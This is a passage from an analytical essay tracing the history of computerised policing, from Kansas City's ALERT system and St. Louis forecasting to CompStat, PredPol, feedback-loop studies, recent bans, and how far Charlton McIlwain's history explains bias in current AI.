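It is also hard to tell whether ALERT reduced crime. According to Maudlin's *1973 Kansas City Crime Commission Report* (1974), published for a citizens' group, the city's crime rate reached a record in 1969, the year after ALERT started, then fell for three years. President Nixon commended the police chief, Clarence Kelley, for the decline, and Kelley became director of the FBI in 1973. This evidence doesn't separate the computer's effect from that of everything else that changed in those years.

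By then, the Kansas City Police Department counted 599,422 people identified by name in ALERT II, more than the roughly 507,000 who lived in the city in 1970, although police elsewhere in Missouri and Kansas also had terminals. The system also held 255,524 arrest records and 122,358 juvenile records. The department had labelled 552 people as known to possess narcotics and 192 as known to sell them, without explaining what evidence it required. Users searched the system by name about two million times in 1973.

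McIlwain claims that criminal justice information systems laid the foundation for racial profiling. ALERT II supports this claim much better than Gass's procedure does, because it stored information about individuals and officers could use it to check the people they stopped. But the department's list of files has no breakdown by race, so it can't show how much the system affected Black residents.

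### The patrol experiments

Thompson says the Kansas City police put Gass's algorithm to use in 1968. Kalat says they used it to divide the city's precincts into 15 beats for an experiment in 1972 and 1973. In his paper, Gass did not name any police department that had adopted the procedure.

George Kelling and colleagues ran the experiment for the Police Foundation, a private research organisation. Their report, *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (1974), describes the beats differently. They started with 24 existing beats in the south of the city and dropped nine as untypical. They then used a computer to sort the other 15 into five groups of three with similar crime, income and racial make-up. The list of patrol areas in the Kansas City Police Department's annual report fits this account. It includes 24 ordinary beats in the south division and was last revised on 1 January 1972,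 nine months before the experiment began. Kalat may have mistaken the computer's matching of beats for the drawing of them. Somebody could have drawn the original 24 with Gass's procedure, but no known document shows this.

In each group of three, the police left patrols unchanged in one beat, ended routine patrols in another, where officers came only when called, and doubled or tripled patrols in the third. After a year, the researchers found no significant difference in crime or in how safe residents felt. Richard Larson, whom Gass had cited on the shape of beats, objected in 1975 that cars answering calls had kept police visible even in the beats without patrols. The three conditions may therefore have differed less than the researchers intended.

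The result is relevant to Gass's procedure no matter who drew the beats. Blumstein's staff had assumed that the threat of arrest deters crime, and more patrols should increase that threat. If doubling routine patrols does not reduce crime, people in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood are stopped more often but get less protection than planners expected.

A separate study, from August 1972 to July 1973, compared ordinary police tactics with two alternatives. Some officers concentrated on high-crime places identified from computer data, while others watched people they suspected of crimes. Kalat reports that neither approach did substantially better than the usual mix of tactics.

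### Operation Robbery Control

Chief Joseph McNamara launched Operation Robbery Control on 4 December 1973. Robberies had risen 15 percent in the first 11 months of the year, and in each of the previous three years December had seen more robberies than the average month. The Kansas City Police Department used computer data to find the times and places with the most robberies, plotted each new one on a map as soon as it happened, and sent officers accordingly. Some wore ordinary clothes and drove rented cars, and others posed as taxi drivers. A make-up artist disguised young policewomen as older women, who were typical victims of purse snatchers.

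Kalat reports that robberies fell by 27 percent. That was roughly the Kansas City Police Department's figure at Christmas, but its final figure was just over 20 percent, compared with December 1972. The department also wrongly described a rise in robbery arrests from 63 to 92 as 27 percent, when it was 46 percent. Robberies for the whole of 1973 still rose by 11.5 percent. Because so many tactics were in use at once and there was no comparison area, nobody can tell from one month's figures how much the computer contributed.

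Kalat also says that police used Gass's algorithm to predict likely sites for robberies and saturated predominantly Black neighbourhoods with patrols. The department mentions neither the algorithm nor the race of the neighbourhoods in its account. Its analysts could see where robberies clustered without Gass's algorithm, which was a procedure for balancing routine workloads. Officers may well have gone mostly to Black neighbourhoods, but confirming this would require deployment records or the addresses of the robberies. Mic's *Slacker's Syllabus*, a popular guide, traces predictive policing to this operation. That is reasonable if the term covers counting past robberies and sending officers to the same places at the same times of day.

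## How far does this history explain predictive policing and current AI?

The history of the 1960s explains the purpose of predictive policing better than the origins of its software. The St. Louis police were already forecasting calls and mapping crime by computer in 1967, but they later stopped using the system. CompStat, the New York police's system of crime statistics, grew out of pins on paper maps. The makers of PredPol, the best-known forecasting program, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. The agencies and ideas of the 1960s lasted longer than the programs did. The history explains much less about current AI outside policing.

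### The claim of descent

McIlwain extends his "cornerstone" claim beyond police patrols. At a Computer History Museum event in April 2021, he said that systems built in the late 1960s to deal with "the race problem" sowed the seeds for face recognition, location tracking and predictions of who will reoffend. In its summary of a podcast interview with him, the Mitchell Center (2023) also credits the work of that period with laying the groundwork for CompStat.

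Software, data, institutions and a way of defining the problem could each link the 1960s to today's systems. The evidence is weakest for software.

### St. Louis

The St. Louis system was a closer technical ancestor of predictive policing than Gass's procedure for drawing beats. An editor's note to Shumate and Crowther's *Quantitative Methods for Optimizing the Allocation of Police Resources* (1966) mentions that Crowther, whose work Gass recommended, was on leave from Indiana University to help build the St. Louis system. With a $170,000 federal grant, the department began in one test district to split its patrol force into officers who answered calls and officers who patrolled to prevent crime. Sergeant Glenn Pauly divided the city into fixed areas of 9 to 12 blocks, and a program matched each street address to its area.

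The computer forecast how many calls would come from each area at different hours, days and seasons. It used exponential smoothing, which in its simplest form is

new forecast = *a* × latest count + (1 − *a*) × old forecast

where *a* is between 0 and 1. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and the forecast was 10 calls, but 20 came in. The new forecast is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13. Recent counts matter most, and older ones gradually fade. Planners drew beats to fit the forecasts and used the officers they had left over for preventive patrol.

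The computer printed maps of recorded crimes, with darker shading for higher counts, but did not forecast crime. The district commander decided where to concentrate preventive patrols. He could get separate maps for eight kinds of crime, such as robbery, purse snatching and burglary at night. By 1968 the department was deploying officers according to when and where crime was heaviest (Brostron, 1968, *Computer-Assisted Resource Allocation Expanded in St Louis*).

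St. Louis had no riot on the scale of Watts or Detroit, and the project's staff justified their work by citing rising crime and the expense of hiring more officers. St. Louis is therefore an awkward case for McIlwain, because it produced the most advanced forecasting of the decade and unrest was not the obvious reason.

The software did not last either. IBM adapted the package and sold it to the Los Angeles police, according to *Model "On the Road"*, a passage in Larson and Odoni's textbook *Urban Operations Research*. Los Angeles then decided to keep officers in their own beats even if callers had to wait longer. The model no longer matched how the department worked, and nobody there could modify it, so it fell into disuse. It also fell into disuse in St. Louis after Pauly was promoted out of the planning office.

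These failures were fairly typical. Colton (1977) found in *Police and Computer Technology* that police computing was growing fastest in routine work such as keeping files and traffic records. He called the results of more ambitious uses, including models for allocating patrols, "somewhat disappointing".

### CompStat and PredPol

In the 1980s, Jack Maple, a New York transit detective, tracked subway robberies with pins on wall maps that he called "Charts of the Future". William Bratton, his former chief in the transit police, became New York's police commissioner in 1994 and promoted him. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Quantify and Punish*, they made each of the city's 77 precincts submit weekly figures and questioned commanders about them at regular meetings. The system was called CompStat, a name Baseline traces to four police employees who needed a file name of no more than eight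 characters for a DOS computer. Maple, who summarized the method as "Put cops on dots" (quoted in Protean's *Violence Quantified*, 2024), could have done most of it without a computer.

PredPol came from professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, who adapted an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks, as The Markup (2021) reported. The company released the software in 2011. Burglars often return to the same street soon after a successful break-in, so the professors treated each crime as something that could set off others nearby. In a simple published version, the expected rate of crime in one 500-by-500-foot box at time *t* is

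λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, *t*ᵢ is the time of each past crime there, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. As in St. Louis, recent events matter more than old ones. But many people who forecast from recent counts end up with a formula like this, so the resemblance is weak evidence that this one came from the St. Louis work.

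Other developers began separately. Robert Cheetham, who later designed a rival program called HunchLab, joined a two-man crime-mapping team at the Philadelphia police in 1997. By his account in The Nation's *What Amazon Taught the Cops*, nobody in senior staff cared whether they were there. The article describes CompStat as part of the ideological foundation of predictive policing, which is a more modest and more plausible claim than saying that one program descended from another.

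Statistical predictions about individuals predate McIlwain's story by decades. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 Illinois parole cases and scored prisoners on 21 factors. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, 1.5 percent of the men with the best scores broke parole, compared with 76 percent of those with the worst. Illinois was using his method by the early 1930s. Modern risk scores such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested, are much more like Burgess's scores than like anything Gass designed.

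### Data, institutions and ideas

Old data probably has little direct effect on forecasts of where crime will happen, because a formula that gives most weight to recent weeks gives almost none to a burglary from 1968. Records about people matter for longer. COMPAS does not use race, but Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) explains how criminal history can stand in for it. Where police patrol more and prosecutors charge more aggressively, a Black defendant can acquire a longer record than a white defendant who behaved the same way.

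McIlwain's best evidence of direct continuity comes from the institutions. The FBI still runs the National Crime Information Center, which it opened in 1967. According to Colton, the LEAA had distributed more than $4.5 billion by 1977, and a significant part had gone to systems such as computerised criminal histories. These agencies and files made it normal for an officer to check a person's name by computer.

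The 1960s definition of the problem also survived. Blumstein's staff treated crime largely as a matter of getting police to the right place quickly, and Maple and PredPol's founders later did much the same. The idea predates 1967, as the police reformer O. W. Wilson published a method for distributing patrols by workload in 1941. The association between Black people and crime is older still. The historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad traces its statistical form to the decades after the 1890 census, in which Black Americans were 12 percent of the population and 30 percent of prisoners. McIlwain himself says that white supremacy existed well before modern computing. It mattered that the government of the 1960s gave these older ideas computers and federal money, but calling the decade a "cornerstone" overstates how much began then.

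### How a feedback loop works

Bunk, introducing its extract from McIlwain, calls the Police Beat Algorithm's outputs "self-fulfilling prophesies". Whether a system's outputs are self-fulfilling depends on who reports the crimes and how planners use the figures.

In the earlier example, police have recorded 600 crimes in the north of a city and 200 in the south, and planners assign six of their eight cars to the north. Suppose each half really has 800 crimes a year, and police record only the crimes they find themselves, 100 per car. Next year they again record 600 crimes in the north and 200 in the south, so the planners assign the cars the same way. The gap in recorded crime stays the same year after year, and each year's figures seem to confirm that the planners were right.

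The gap grows if planners move cars to the area with more recorded crime. If they move one car north each year, they will record 700 crimes in the north and 100 in the south, then 800 and none, so the south will appear to have no crime.

If victims report crimes, the loop weakens. Suppose victims report 400 crimes in each half regardless of patrols, and each car finds another 50. The results, rounding to whole cars, are:

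| Year | Cars north / south | Recorded crimes north / south |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 2 | 700 / 500 |
| 2 | 5 / 3 | 650 / 550 |
| 3 | 4 / 4 | 600 / 600 |

Without rounding, the north's excess share of the cars is multiplied each year by *r*, the proportion of recorded crimes that patrols find. Here *r* is 400 / 1,200, or one-third, so the north's share falls from 75 percent to 58, then 53, and approaches 50. If patrols find every recorded crime, *r* is 1 and the excess stays the same.

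Drug possession data is therefore a much riskier input than burglary data. Aaron Sankin, a reporter at The Markup, told Numlock News that PredPol used both victims' calls and crimes officers found themselves.

Victims' reports can mislead planners too. A 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, *Predictive policing algorithms are racist. They need to be dismantled*, gives the example of Amy Cooper, a white woman who called the police on a Black birdwatcher in Central Park after he asked her to leash her dog. People who distrust the police may also underreport crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova simulated underreporting in 2021 with survey data from Bogotá and found that forecasts missed crime in districts where victims reported less of it. In an American city, such forecasts could send too few police to a Black neighbourhood rather than too many.

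### What the studies found

The best-known studies date from 2016 to 2018. In 2018 Ensign and colleagues proved how a runaway loop can arise, using a model in which each coloured ball in an urn stands for a neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball and send an officer to that neighbourhood. They put the ball back and, if the officer finds a crime, add another of the same colour. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, the officer eventually goes there almost every day. Reports from residents weaken the effect but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues proposed correcting it by giving less weight to crimes that officers discover in places where the police were already likely to go.

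In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by the Oakland police and compared its targets with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city and was about as common among Black residents as white ones, but the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people. This is strong evidence about drug records but weaker evidence about PredPol in practice, because the company said it did not forecast drug crime.

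Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler published the main field evidence in 2018, from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Each day, chance determined whether officers got a map of target boxes from the algorithm or from a police analyst. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, so they had a financial interest in the result, though randomisation makes it hard to dismiss. But the trial compared the software with an analyst who used the same police records, so it would not have revealed whether both sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

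The Markup analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 law enforcement agencies and found that the software tended to target poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. Singal objected in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* that the journalists had not tested whether the predictions were accurate. The objection is fair because a heavily targeted neighbourhood might really have more burglaries, and its residents might want the police to come.

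In 2023, Sankin and Surya Mattu tested the accuracy of 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that police later recorded, a success rate below half a percent. Crime is rare in any one small box during a single shift, so any method would probably have had a low success rate. To judge the software properly, they would have needed to compare its boxes with ones chosen at random or by an analyst. Even so, a department that paid for the forecasts got very little that its officers could act on.

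A 2025 simulation for Baltimore by Semsar and colleagues complicates the argument about race. They compared predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on places with many past crimes, and found feedback loops in both. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate in the short term but amplified bias faster. In some runs the bias was toward over-policing white neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and its records, which readers of McIlwain's history would not expect.

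### Where police use it, and what the law allows

Santa Cruz, California, was one of PredPol's first customers and in June 2020 became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Los Angeles dropped PredPol that spring, citing its budget, and New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within a year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers. It had already bought HunchLab, and it still sells patrol-planning software based on HunchLab under another name. That link is documented, but nobody has shown that CompStat inherited software from the police systems of the 1960s.

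Programs that target people have done worse. In 2019, Chicago ended its list of people at risk of shooting someone or being shot. A RAND study of an early version had found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims but were more likely to be arrested for shootings. According to Broussard, the sheriff's watchlist in Pasco County, Florida, led to the harassment of almost 1,000 people in five years. The sheriff's office settled a lawsuit in December 2024 and admitted that it had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights.

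Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, so a program like PredPol would usually be legal. The United States has no comparable federal ban, and its limits come mostly from cities.

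Britain has moved toward more predictive policing. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 British police forces had used tools to forecast where crime would happen and 11 had used tools to predict individuals' behaviour. That August the government announced £4 million in initial funding for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales, which it wants in operation by 2030. American urban unrest in the 1960s cannot explain much of this, though British police share the idea that a map of past crime should guide where officers go.

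### The case for numbers

Reformers have often brought numbers into policing to make it fairer. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that Bratton took over departments in crisis and offered data as a remedy for corruption and bias. When he arrived in New York, the Mollen Commission had recently exposed brutality and theft by officers, and serious crimes in poor Black and Latino areas routinely went unsolved. CompStat made commanders answer for those crimes. Murders fell from 2,245 in 1990 to 673 in 2000, although the decline began before CompStat and murders also fell in other big cities.

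The same system rewarded officers for arrests and tickets. A department that counts crimes but not unjustified stops will hold its commanders accountable only for crime. Between 2001 and 2013, Black and Latino people were 57 percent of New York's population but received about 80 percent of misdemeanour arrests and summonses.

Some researchers make a similar case for risk scores in court. Melissa Hamilton, a legal scholar, told MIT Technology Review that the alternative to a score is "a human decision maker's black-box brain". In one study, judges in Cook County, Illinois, spent an average of 30 seconds on each pretrial hearing. *Deliberate Disorder*, a law review essay, objects that people on every side of this debate assume human judgment is something to overcome.

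McIlwain's congressional testimony suggests how he would answer. In *Statement by Charlton McIlwain* (2019), he cited a study in which algorithmic mortgage lenders discriminated 40 percent less than lenders who met applicants face to face, but still charged Black and Latino borrowers more. He concluded that technical fixes are worth making but cannot solve the underlying injustice. On policing, he would probably accept that an algorithm can be less biased than an officer, but ask why the city responds to the problem with a patrol. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes something, because a 40 percent reduction in discrimination is a large benefit for the people affected.

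McIlwain also told Congress that designers should work out how a system will affect each racial group rather than take a race-blind approach. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp's 2020 study of about 68,000 people supports him. They got the best balance between Black and white defendants when the algorithm used race explicitly and set a higher threshold for classifying a Black person as high risk, which existing tools may not legally do.

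### Jefferson and Benjamin

The geographer Brian Jefferson covers some of the same history in *Digitize and Punish* (2020), focusing on Chicago and New York. He is more interested than McIlwain in how databases extended the reach of prisons and courts into poor neighbourhoods, and in the economic system that left people there without work. He also puts more emphasis on institutions and records, where the evidence for continuity is better, and his argument doesn't depend on a single founding algorithm.

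The sociologist Ruha Benjamin covers much more than policing in *Race After Technology* (2019). The Nation's *The Racist Roots of New Technology* describes her subject as the practices and rhetoric of the whole technology industry and notes her heavy use of secondary sources. In the Truthout interview *Black Communities Are Already Living in a Tech Dystopia*, she stresses that institutional racism does not need malicious intent, although intent is often present. This position avoids the problem McIlwain creates by writing of conspiracy, but it also means she says less about who made a particular decision in 1966.

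### McIlwain on current AI

McIlwain's testimony covered finance and jobs, not policing. He warned that automation would hit Black and Latino workers hardest because the industry already employed so few of them, and he repeated Bayard Rustin's call to plan ahead. His example of a harmful government system was MiDAS, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of Michigan residents of unemployment fraud. He blamed bad data and the lack of human review, neither of which depends on what happened in Kansas City or Watts.

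In his 2020 abstract on AI ethics, McIlwain asks what the future might look like if racial justice advocates helped to decide which tools to build and how to use them, but he does not propose a procedure for involving them. By 2023 he was spending most of his time on the future of technology and on building networks of researchers. In his interview that year, he calls technology "fundamentally a tool for oppression" but takes some hope from technologists of colour who refuse to believe that technology can't improve. He does not discuss language models in any of these texts.

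McIlwain's history of police data applies to fewer AI systems than his argument about who defines the problem, which can apply to almost any of them. In face recognition, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. A likely cause was that developers had trained the programs on too few dark-skinned faces. Police records would not produce that error, though McIlwain's history may help explain why police departments wanted face recognition.

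Lending has its own history of segregation and predatory mortgages, which McIlwain knows well from working as an expert witness in two lawsuits. Language models learn mainly from large collections of text. Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that several models then in use were more likely to recommend convicting a hypothetical defendant who wrote in African American English than one who wrote in standard English. Decades of crime reporting may have contributed to this bias, but so may much other writing, and nobody has measured how much of the bias began with the police.
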